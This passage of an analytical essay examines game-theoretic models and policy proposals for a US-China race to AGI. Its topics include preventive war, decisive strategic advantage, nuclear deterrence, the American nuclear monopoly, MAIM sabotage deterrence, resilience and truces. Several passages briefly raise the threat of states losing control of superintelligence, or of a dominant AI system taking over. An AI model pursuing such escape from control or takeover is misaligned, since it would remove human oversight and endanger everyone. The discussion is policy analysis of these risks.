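*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested Fearon's model of preventive war with 72 students. One player proposed how to divide a benefit, and the other could accept or force a lottery for all of it, which cost each player 0.2. The proposer had a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70 percent chance after that. Half the students played with a 30 percent chance of another round and half with a 70 percent chance. Under these payoffs, preventive conflict makes sense once the chance of another round is above 50 percent.

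Students met each of the other 11 participants in their session once, then went through all the pairings again. The table gives the share of first-round offers they rejected:

| | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, first time through | 24% | 43% |
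| Offers of at least 0.7, second time through | 35% | 61% |

The difference across all offers the second time through is fairly weak evidence (p = 0.08, one-sided test). The comparison of generous offers is more convincing (p < 0.01). It is also more relevant, because with a short future a proposer had to offer about 0.73 to make peace the better choice, and many students rejected lower offers, as the theory predicts.

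The theory predicts no conflict with the short future and constant conflict with the long one. Experience seems to have moved the students towards this behaviour, but they remained far from it. Tingley also ran the long-future game with a class on game theory. Students who had already heard a lecture on repeated games rejected 9 percent more offers than those who had not, with an uncertainty range from 5 percent fewer to 25 percent more. That range is too wide to show that understanding the game makes people more aggressive.

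McBride and Skaperdas tested their model with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two players shared 100 points a round and paid 30 each for arms. Each player chose once between "split" and "flip", and if either chose "flip", they fought. A fight destroyed 30 points in the first round. A random draw then gave one player all 100 points in every later round, with no arms to pay for, and left the other with nothing. The researchers avoided the language of war and conflict.

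The chance of another round was 0, 50 or 75 percent. Fighting has the higher expected payoff when this chance is above one third, because 30/(30 + 30 + 30) = 1/3.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs who both chose to split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

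The chance that the game would continue had a large effect. Of the 72 students, 39 chose to fight more often when that chance was 50 or 75 percent than when the game was certain to end. But their choices did not differ significantly between 50 and 75 percent, even though the advantage of fighting was much larger at 75. A third of choices were still for peace when fighting was worth almost twice as much, perhaps because some students disliked the risk or the unequal result. Peace was nevertheless rare, because either player could start a fight alone.

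Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities at the same university for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players cooperated more when they could expect more rounds. The contrast is good evidence that the effect of patience depends on what a victory does to later rounds. It does not show which of the two games matches what American and Chinese leaders believe about AI.

Reciprocity also could not develop in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, because players made a single decision per match and a peaceful choice automatically applied to every later round. Real governments could build trust, renegotiate, or cut their spending on arms. In an earlier version of the paper, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) accepted that peaceful and violent equilibria might coexist if states could sustain disarmament through threats of retaliation, but they argued that patience no longer clearly favours the peaceful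 one.

### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

In the worked example, a large enough chance of disaster stops the race. David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* seems to remove even that limit. Two states are able to deploy AGI, and each decides whether to go first. The system is safe with probability π and worth V if it is safe. A disaster costs each state D, whichever of them caused it. Deployment costs I, and the state that goes second gets a share S of the benefits. The payoffs are

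Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, cancels out, and leading is better than following if

V > I/[(1 − 2S)π].

Suppose the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, deployment costs 10, and the follower gets nothing. A state would then deploy if V were above 12.5, whether a disaster would cost it 100 or 1,000. Yet its expected payoff from deploying is positive only if V is above 37.5 when a disaster costs 100, or above 262.5 when it costs 1,000. Between the two thresholds, a state would deploy even though its expected payoff is negative. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It widens as D rises because the upper threshold increases, but a higher D does not make anyone deploy sooner.

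This result assumes that if one state waits, its rival deploys a system that is just as dangerous. The follower's payoff therefore includes the full risk of disaster, and waiting never makes anyone safer.

We can test how much the assumption matters by supposing that the rival deploys with probability r if this state waits. If neither deploys, both get 0. With S at 0, going first is better only if

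V > [I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D]/π.

| Chance that the rival deploys if this state waits (r) | V needed if D = 100 | V needed if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The size of the disaster matters once waiting has some chance of preventing it. Even a 10 percent chance triples the threshold when D is 1,000. Tan acknowledges this when comparing AGI with nuclear weapons. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not attack preserves the peace, so a more destructive war makes both sides more reluctant to start one.

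The suicide region also looks different once each state's choice can depend on the other's. If V is between the two thresholds, both states deploying is an equilibrium, and so is both waiting, as in a trust dilemma. If V is 20 and D is 100, a state deploys only if it sees more than a 70 percent chance that its rival would otherwise deploy. If D is 1,000, that chance must exceed 97 percent. Fear of disaster makes a state less willing to start a race on mere suspicion, though a race is still possible.

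Delay can matter even if the rival is certain to deploy eventually. Tan assumes that safety improves with time spent on research, but compares leading and following at the same moment. If waiting gave the rival time to raise the chance of safety from 80 to 85 percent, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 75 when D is 1,000.

The states may also disagree about whose system is safer. Tan shows that a state that trusts its own system more than its rival's has another reason to go first, and that this reason grows with D. If it thinks its own system is 80 percent safe and its rival's is 79 percent safe, a D of 1,000 makes it willing to deploy even if V is 0. This could be a serious problem between Washington and Beijing, since each may believe it is the more responsible developer.

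For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alarms governments without destroying them, would stop a race. It would raise governments' estimate of D. A higher D doesn't change the original threshold, and it strengthens the case for going first if each side trusts itself more than its rival. But if governments thought that waiting might lead the rival to wait too, a higher D would favour restraint. At r = 90 percent, raising D from 100 to 1,000 increases the threshold from 15 to 37.5.

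Tan mostly assumes that a rival will accelerate by default, but how likely a rival is to respond to restraint is an empirical question. The assumption may be reasonable in the last days before deployment, if each side believes the other is ready and will win everything by going first. It is much less convincing years earlier, when governments can still observe each other and change course. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants, for instance, responded strongly to what their opponents had just done.

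Tan also claims that the result holds however patient the players are. The threshold does stay the same, but V rises with patience if the benefits of AGI arrive over many years. A benefit of 1 a year is worth 10 at δ = 0.9 and 20 at δ = 0.95, so with a threshold of 12.5, the less patient state would wait and the more patient one would deploy. If each saw an even chance that the rival would wait too, and D rose from 100 to 200 with the same increase in patience, the thresholds would be 25 and 37.5, and both would wait.

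## Whether AI could give one state a lasting decisive advantage

Patience gives a state reason to race only if the winner would keep its advantage. Experts disagree about whether AI could give a state such a lasting advantage, partly because they are often arguing about different claims. Mateusz, who studied the question at the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes the claim that some possible AI system could let a superpower dominate the world from the claim that the United States could build such a system soon enough to justify the investment. One can reasonably accept the first claim and doubt the second.

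The second claim is true only if four conditions all hold. A state must have a large enough lead over its rival, and it must turn that lead into military power before the rival can respond. The resulting advantage must last, and the state's leaders must be willing to use it. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the claim would have a 24 percent chance of being true. At 90 percent each, it would have a 66 percent chance. The conditions are related, however, because a very fast advance in AI would make several of them more likely.

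### The case for a decisive lead

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts decades, rivals have time to copy the leader, but if it lasts days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months may finish before the next one begins. The winner could then block its competitors and become a "singleton", Bostrom's word for an authority with no rival in the world.

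Suppose two states follow the same path, one six months behind the other. The capability gap between them depends on how quickly capability doubles:

| Time for capability to double | Gap from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1.8 months | 10 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 2 weeks | About 8,000 times |

Even a very large gap may be temporary. Suppose capability doubles every month but stops growing after ten doublings. The leader reaches the ceiling in month 10, and a rival six months behind reaches it in month 16. The leader is 64 times as capable as its rival from month 6 to month 10, and then the gap shrinks until it disappears in month 16. The leader would have to use its advantage within those few months or find a way to stop the rival's progress.

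Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected automated AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years destroyed Iraq's army with few losses of its own. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress at the old pace.

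The Gulf War shows how technology can decide a battle, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The United States overthrew him in 2003, then struggled to control Iraq. Mateusz cites Iraq, Vietnam and Afghanistan as evidence that being much more powerful than an opponent is not enough to subjugate it. These wars mattered less to Washington than a contest for world domination would, so they are only a partial guide to how such a contest would go.

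Aschenbrenner's technical forecast has held up better so far than his political one. AI has advanced quickly, and the date he gave for AGI has not yet passed. He also expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI and make an all-out effort to build it, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that AI+, China's most comprehensive national plan for the technology, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 contains only a promise to "explore development paths" for it. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race to build AGI either. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers.

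Scholars call the present international system anarchy because no authority stands above the states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy and place itself at the top. The paper treats this as a reason to avoid a race, because a state could lose the race or provoke a war, and an uncontrolled superintelligence might end up at the top instead.

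Rendall and colleagues also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan for using an American victory, in which the United States would get far enough ahead to slow down when necessary, make its systems safe and then set the terms of an international safety regime. They argue that this requires China to refrain from attacking while it falls behind, and then to submit without unacceptable losses. It also requires an American government that cares about safety once it has won. They share Katzke and Futerman's worry about a concentration of power at home.

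### How far ahead one state could get

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether a decisive lead is likely at all. They point out that people who favour a race often assume that AI at some particular level would defeat everything below it. Progress may be more gradual, in which case a state with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Being first to AGI would then matter much less than being far ahead.

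A rival has several ways to stay close. It can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a method called distillation, or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale of computer security, where the top level can withstand a determined effort by a major state. They doubt that the companies could reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. A state that feared defeat might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

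Theft would not close every gap, because a stolen model still needs chips to run on. Colin Kahl, a former senior American defence official, wrote in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. With the same model, Chinese companies could run only about one seventh as many copies. That difference matters little if people still do most of the research, but if AI does it, the country with more chips could do more research and pull ahead again.

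The prospect of automated research is also the main argument against the view that progress will be gradual. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI would quickly build a better one, and a small lead could become very large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid development would make it harder for any government to keep control of its AI, and that a state without that control has no strategic advantage. This is a good argument against expecting a safe victory, but the rival would still be in danger, since it might be conquered by a leader that kept control of its AI or destroyed if the leader lost control.

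Whether the two states face a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on whether racing could bring a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the other races. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because it may not bring domination. With these values, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. The numbers are only illustrative, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone were worth even slightly more than 3.

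Kahl expects neither side to win outright. Chinese firms are catching up in the most capable models, and for many practical tasks, such as translation or routine code, the gap is already marginal. China may do better at putting AI into factories and machines and at spreading cheaper models abroad, while the United States keeps its lead in computing power and the most advanced services. Kahl calls the likely result "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". His earlier paper with Jim Mitre of RAND, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (Kahl and Mitre, 2025), argued that the two countries were competing in at least five races.

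This is a convincing description of AI in early 2026. It is weaker as a forecast, because automated research could make one of those races more important than all the others. If computing power determined how fast AI improved itself, the American advantage in chips might outweigh China's strength in manufacturing. But turning better AI into weapons would still require factories.

Recent evidence makes a fast takeoff more plausible. METR's figures from November 2026 show AI time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering, and that this was arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

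But these figures measure how fast the leading models are improving, not the gap between countries. If China stayed six months behind, the gap would grow only if the doubling time shortened. Time horizons also do not measure military power. The evidence from late 2026 therefore supports the claim that a lead of several months could become more valuable, but not that it would be decisive.

### What a lead could do against nuclear weapons

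Even a country with a large lead in AI would face a rival whose nuclear weapons could destroy its cities. James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI is unlikely to change this. A nuclear-armed state can destroy a country without first defeating its army, so it doesn't need to match its enemy's economy or armed forces to be safe from invasion. North Korea has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it. Even very rapid economic growth from AI would not by itself remove that protection.

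To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy its rival's weapons before they could be used or stop nearly all of them in flight. Fearon considers both unlikely. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons, then destroy them at almost the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together in an operation that nobody could test realistically beforehand.

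A first strike that must destroy every target is likely to fail even when each attack is very reliable. Suppose there are 200 targets and each attack independently has a 99 percent chance of success. The chance of destroying all 200 is only 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per target it rises to 82 percent, so there is still nearly a one-in-five chance that something survives. Real failures would not be independent, since one mistaken assumption about mobile launchers could let all of them survive. AI might make each attack more reliable, but a government could not be sure by how much without starting the war.

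The defender can also respond by building decoys, moving its launchers at random and disconnecting command systems from outside networks. If missile defences improve, it can hide weapons on the seabed, as Russia might do with its nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon, or smuggle them into the attacker's country. Fearon notes that a cyberattack on nuclear command systems would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

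The best reply to this argument is to combine a first strike with a missile defence, as described earlier, so that the defence has to stop only the warheads that survive the strike. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, the strike destroys 95 percent of them, and the defence stops each of the remaining 30 with 95 percent probability. There is still a 79 percent chance that at least one gets through. If both figures rise to 99 percent, only six warheads survive the strike, and the chance that at least one gets through falls to 6 percent. A reckless government that believed these numbers might accept that risk, but it would be relying on two untested systems instead of one.

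*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* accepts that a monopoly on power would probably require overcoming nuclear deterrence, which it calls "a high bar", but suggests that superintelligence might produce "superweapons" that could do it. Rendall and colleagues go further, suggesting that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They also argue that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

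Fearon anticipates part of this reply. If we may attribute to AI any power that the laws of physics allow, we can imagine endless threats and have no way to plan against them. Racing for such powers would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. The gorilla comparison does show that we should not treat nuclear deterrence as permanently secure, but it gives us no way to estimate how likely deterrence is to fail, so it is a poor basis for betting on victory.

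A second reply is that a state could use AI to dominate a rival without invading it. An AI system that could persuade the rival's leaders or population to accept anything would make the rival's missiles irrelevant. Fearon admits that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument, but he considers it fanciful and expects AI propaganda mostly to increase division and distrust. This is one of the weaker parts of his case, because a state might gain a great deal from persuasion well short of mind control. Still, influencing an election or weakening public trust falls far short of lasting control over a nuclear power.

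The most important disagreement may be over how long AI would take to change the balance of power. A new weapon design can affect a war only after testing, manufacturing, training and thousands of organisational decisions. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same volume as Fearon, assumes that more than a few years would pass between the arrival of AGI and its wide use in major economies and armed forces. A rival could use that time to disperse its weapons or improve its own AI. If AI also ran the factories and organised the work, the delay might be much shorter.

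In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale suggests asking what materials each route to a decisive advantage requires, how long it would take and how others could counter it. A cyberweapon needs only a computer, whereas a fleet of drones needs a large industry. The fastest routes are therefore mostly digital, and Fearon's arguments about disconnected systems and surviving submarines apply most directly to them.

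Fearon allows that a lead could be useful. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting might help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. If one side could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling the other's communications, it might win a conventional war quickly. These advantages are very valuable and could justify some racing, but the loser would still have its government, its nuclear weapons and a chance to compete again.

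### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest historical case of one state holding a decisive new weapon is the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with this period. The United States did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building a bomb, though some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening war to keep the Soviets from getting one.

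The monopoly was less powerful than it looked. The United States had about 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It kept none of them assembled, and only about 30 of its bombers could carry them. In May 1949 an American military committee led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon examined a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but it did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender on its own, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

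The atomic bomb made American leaders confident enough to promise to defend Western Europe while keeping a fairly small army. It may also have discouraged Stalin from attacking the aircraft that supplied West Berlin during the blockade of 1948 and 1949. But it did not prevent the blockade or the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The bomb was hard to use as a threat in disputes that did not seem worth an atomic war.

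American leaders had practical and moral reasons to reject preventive war. NSC 68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, concluded that a surprise attack would probably not force a Soviet surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant. That September, President Harry Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators. Officials had also expected the American nuclear monopoly to last longer. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month, using a design based on information from spies.

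In *Superintelligent takeover*, Walker attributes American restraint to "quintessentially human considerations" and suggests that a dominant AI system might face few such barriers. That explanation is incomplete. The Harmon committee's findings show that the United States could not have been confident of winning even if its leaders had been ruthless. The case is therefore weaker evidence about willingness to dominate than it first appears, because the United States never had an easy and reliable way to impose its will.

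The comparison with AI is weak in other ways. A bomb could not help design or build the next bomb, whereas AI might speed up its own improvement. Each bomb also required scarce plutonium or uranium, while a developer can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it owns. Both differences could make an AI lead larger and quicker to use. But the lead could also be harder to use, because China has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, while the Soviet Union had none before 1949.

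Leaders might also be more willing to use an advantage in AI than a nuclear one. Truman could have fully exploited the American nuclear monopoly only by killing millions of people. If AI let a government disable its rival's weapons without killing anyone, perhaps by taking control of the rival's computers, moral objections would be weaker, and so would the fear of public disgust.

How long an advantage lasts depends partly on whether the leading state is willing to stop its rivals from catching up. The American nuclear monopoly ended because Soviet scientists and spies worked to catch up and the United States did not stop them. A state that led in AI and left its rival alone would probably face the same problem. To make its advantage permanent, it would have to prevent others from building comparable systems, which could require continued surveillance and force inside a nuclear-armed country.

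### Acting on a false belief

Soviet leaders could not know in 1945 that the United States would hold back, and they did not wait to find out. Mueller argues more generally that whether a rivalry over AGI stays peaceful depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and that those beliefs may be wrong. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack the American programme even if Fearon is right that the weapons were safe.

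Suppose leaders believe there is a probability b that their rival's AI programme will bring it a decisive victory, which would be a loss of 100 for them. They would lose 5 by attacking the programme, and the attack has an even chance of stopping it. The expected benefit of attacking is 50b, so they attack if b is above 10 percent. The decision depends on what they believe, so they could attack even if the true probability is zero. They would then lose 5 and risk a wider war to prevent a victory that would not have happened.

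For a war to start this way, leaders would need a reason to attack and would have to believe that attacking was better than waiting. Mueller cites Japan, which chose a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, but warns against assuming that China would feel the same about AGI. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work, then copy the results and use them better. An attack would then destroy research they hoped to exploit.

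Other factors might also keep fear from leading to war. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see strong evidence of it. They also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think leaders might accept the risk if the other side's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. The most dangerous time may therefore come when a government has enough evidence of rapid progress to be frightened but too little to tell whether the lead would be decisive.

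False beliefs about decisive advantage can also do harm long before anyone considers an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race that itself endangers the United States. If both governments cut safety testing because each expects the other to gain such an advantage, they raise the risk of an accident even if neither could gain it.

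The US and Chinese governments seem to hold different beliefs about whether AI could give one state a lasting decisive advantage. Transformer reports that the idea of a decisive strategic advantage and the expectation that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly became popular in Washington policy circles under President Joe Biden. Officials under President Trump are divided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Chinese planners compare AI with electricity and the steam engine, technologies that many countries can use at once.

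Public plans are imperfect evidence of what leaders believe, especially in China, where a secret military programme would not appear in a five-year plan. Beliefs can also spread from one country to the other. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2025 complained about the first line of the new American AI Action Plan, which said that the United States was in a race for global dominance. The participant said it had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

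## Arrangements meant to stop either side winning outright

A government that fears a final defeat has little reason to wait, even if the fear is mistaken. Several proposals therefore try to ensure that neither the United States nor China can win a race outright. The two would then still face each other afterwards, and each could again make its restraint depend on the other's.

Such an arrangement does not have to make victory impossible. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, which pays 3 a year for mutual care, 1 for mutual haste and 5 to a state that is hasty alone. Suppose a state that cheats has a probability w of winning outright before its rival responds, and that victory is worth 8 a year from the next year on. If it fails to win, both states are hasty forever. At δ = 0.9, permanent care is worth 30 and cheating is worth

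5 + 0.9[80w + 10(1 − w)] = 14 + 63w.

Care is the better choice if w is below about 25 percent. If victory were worth 20 a year, w would have to be below about 9 percent. More patience hardly raises the limit on w. With victory worth 8, the limit stays below 29 percent however high δ is.

To keep w low, each side must be able to detect a breach and respond before the other side benefits from it. Each must also still be able to do this years later, when the technology has changed. Most of the proposals meet one or two of these requirements well and the rest badly.

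### Threatening sabotage

The most widely discussed proposal relies on threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a situation named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

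Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to superintelligence will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. Both outcomes threaten a rival's survival, so the rival will sabotage the project before it succeeds, perhaps by secretly degrading a training run or bombing a data centre. A state that expects this has little to gain from racing. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

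Sabotage removes the gains from cheating, unlike the punishments in most repeated games. Grim trigger, for example, lets the cheat keep its gains and punishes it in later rounds. Sabotage could therefore work on a state that does not care about its reputation or about trade after the race.

However, for this to work, the rival must notice the project in time, decide to attack, and succeed. If each of these has a 90 percent chance, given the ones before it, the cheat still wins 27 percent of the time, which is slightly too often in the example above. If victory is worth 20 a year instead of 8, each chance has to be about 97 percent. A second attempt would improve the rival's odds if there were time for one.

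*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises the objections that Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND raised in an earlier essay. The three do not find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and they see no obvious point at which to attack.

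The objection about hundreds of targets is strong against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but weaker against a plan to spoil one training run, which might take only a few corrupted files. Quiet sabotage can fail to deter, however, because engineers may blame a failed run on their own mistakes and start again. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium.

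The lack of a clear threshold is harder to answer. Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance each year of beginning a bid for domination, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 percent of years when a bid begins and 5 percent of years when none does. Only about 27 percent of alarms would be real, and in ten years with no bid there would be a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a threat works only if a state that behaves well can expect to be left alone. Suppose a careful state in the example faced a 5 percent chance each year of a mistaken attack, followed by permanent mutual haste. Care would then be worth about 24 instead of 30, and the limit on w would fall from 25 to about 16 percent.

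Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that MAIM would need maintenance. They recommend that states communicate clear escalation ladders, build data centres far from cities and let each other see some of what happens inside. They also distinguish "subnuclear dominance," which leaves nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly" that would overturn it. A state could in principle attack only to stop bids for monopoly, but the same training run might produce either kind of advantage, or neither.

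The threat may also expire. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks may be able to prevent the attack. The rival therefore has a reason to strike early, when the evidence is weakest. Fearon's model of preventive war has the same structure.

The threat of sabotage might still deter an open sprint for superintelligence, which both sides could recognise. It is poorly suited to deterring the gradual improvement now under way, because no single month's progress would justify an attack.

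### Surviving a rival's breakthrough

Cold War deterrence depended on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this by relying on a constant threat to strike first. He instead proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, invest in intelligence about each other's progress, and avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, each would make itself hard to defeat by dispersing, hiding and hardening its data centres and by protecting its power grids and other critical systems.

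Frelinger and Mueller propose a similar strategy for the United States, which they call AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI development more resilient, so that an attack would achieve little, and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Frelinger and Mueller present this as a way to avoid disaster whatever path AI takes, rather than a way to win the race or slow it down.

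Resilience has a clear advantage over the other proposals because it does not depend on detecting a rival's attempt to win. A state with surviving missiles, working networks and its own AI programme can respond even if it missed the warning signs. Resilience also reduces the gain from winning, since a loser that kept its independence could copy the winner's technology. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this removes much of the temptation to be hasty.

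The strategy does much less about accidents. Two resilient rivals could both skip safety tests, confident that neither would conquer the other, and one might still lose control of its system. Mazarr counts work on alignment and control as part of resilience, and suggests that Washington and Beijing coordinate on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. But these are separate policies, and hiding a data centre does not encourage either one.

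Hiding data centres can even make restraint harder to verify, because a site concealed well enough to survive an attack is also concealed from inspectors. Mazarr and Hendrycks's group give opposite advice on concealment, since MAIM depends on rivals being able to see and reach each other's data centres. A government that wanted both verification and protection from attack could harden its sites or build spare ones without hiding them, though this would cost more.

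The promise not to attack is also hard to verify, because a state can train hackers to break into a rival's laboratory without anyone outside knowing. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to be enough, and treats them as a baseline for further measures.

Governments that aim only to stay even can still end up in a race. If each government's estimate of the other's progress could be wrong by three months in either direction, a cautious government would want to appear at least three months ahead to be sure that it was not behind. They cannot both be three months ahead. Better intelligence would reduce this problem, which is one reason Mazarr gives intelligence such a large role.

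Much depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and unevenly across fields. If that is right, no single advance would disarm a rival, and each side would have time to adapt. Mazarr adds that most reports describe Chinese experts as also expecting a gradual contest. If automated research greatly sped up progress, resilience would still be worth having, but a state might not be able to update its defences quickly enough.

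### Stopping on equal terms

Both states can also prevent an outright win by stopping, or slowing to an agreed pace, while neither is far ahead. If the truce collapsed, they would resume from about the same position, so neither would lose much by having trusted the other. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty worked partly in this way, although it set a ratio between the fleets rather than making them equal.

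A truce is safe only if a secret project would take longer than the other side needs to detect it and restart its own. Suppose a decisive system requires a year of work by all the computing power in the United States. A secret American project using 10 percent of that power would take ten years, which should be long enough for someone to notice. Chinese companies have about one seventh as much computing power, so a secret project using 10 percent of theirs would take about seventy years. China would have to hide about 70 percent of its chips to finish in ten years.

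Equal terms are hard to define because the United States has more chips. If each side could leave 10 percent of its chips unmonitored, the United States would be able to break out of the agreement much faster. If each could leave the same number unmonitored, the United States would have to open a larger share of its industry to monitoring. A freeze on training would preserve whatever lead existed on the day it began, and the two governments would probably disagree about how large that lead was.

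These times would also shrink as methods improved. If the computing power needed for the system halved every year, a secret American project that started three years later would need 15 months at most. The limits on unmonitored chips would have to tighten regularly, and the two sides would have to bargain again each time.

Both sides also need to keep the ability to restart. A government that sent its researchers home and let its data centres decay might need a year to resume, while a rival that kept its teams together could resume in a week. The rival could break the truce with little fear of the response. Keeping research teams intact and working on safety would make a truce easier to enforce, though also easier to break.

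Washington currently wants to stay ahead of China in AI rather than accept parity. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a leading American participant in the AI talks with China, called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

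### Sharing technology with the side that is behind

A leader might instead try to persuade its rival to leave the race. In Stafford and Trager's model, introduced earlier, paying the rival to leave can fail, but sharing technology may work.

Suppose the two states can divide benefits of 10 a year forever if they don't race. A race would give the winner all 10 and harm each state by the equivalent of 2 a year. The laggard is one year behind and would win 40 percent of the time. Racing is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 a year to the laggard and 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 a year to the leader. If the leader gives the laggard 4 a year to stay out and keeps 6, both are better off than if they raced.

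The arrangement can break down if the leader keeps working while the laggard stops. After two years the laggard might have only a 15 percent chance of winning, so racing would be worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 a year to it. It would not resume racing even if the payments stopped, so the leader would stop paying.

At δ = 0.9, two payments of 4 are worth 7.6 to the laggard, while racing from the start is worth 20, so the laggard refuses the deal. It would refuse even if the leader handed over all 10 in both years, because those payments would be worth only 19.

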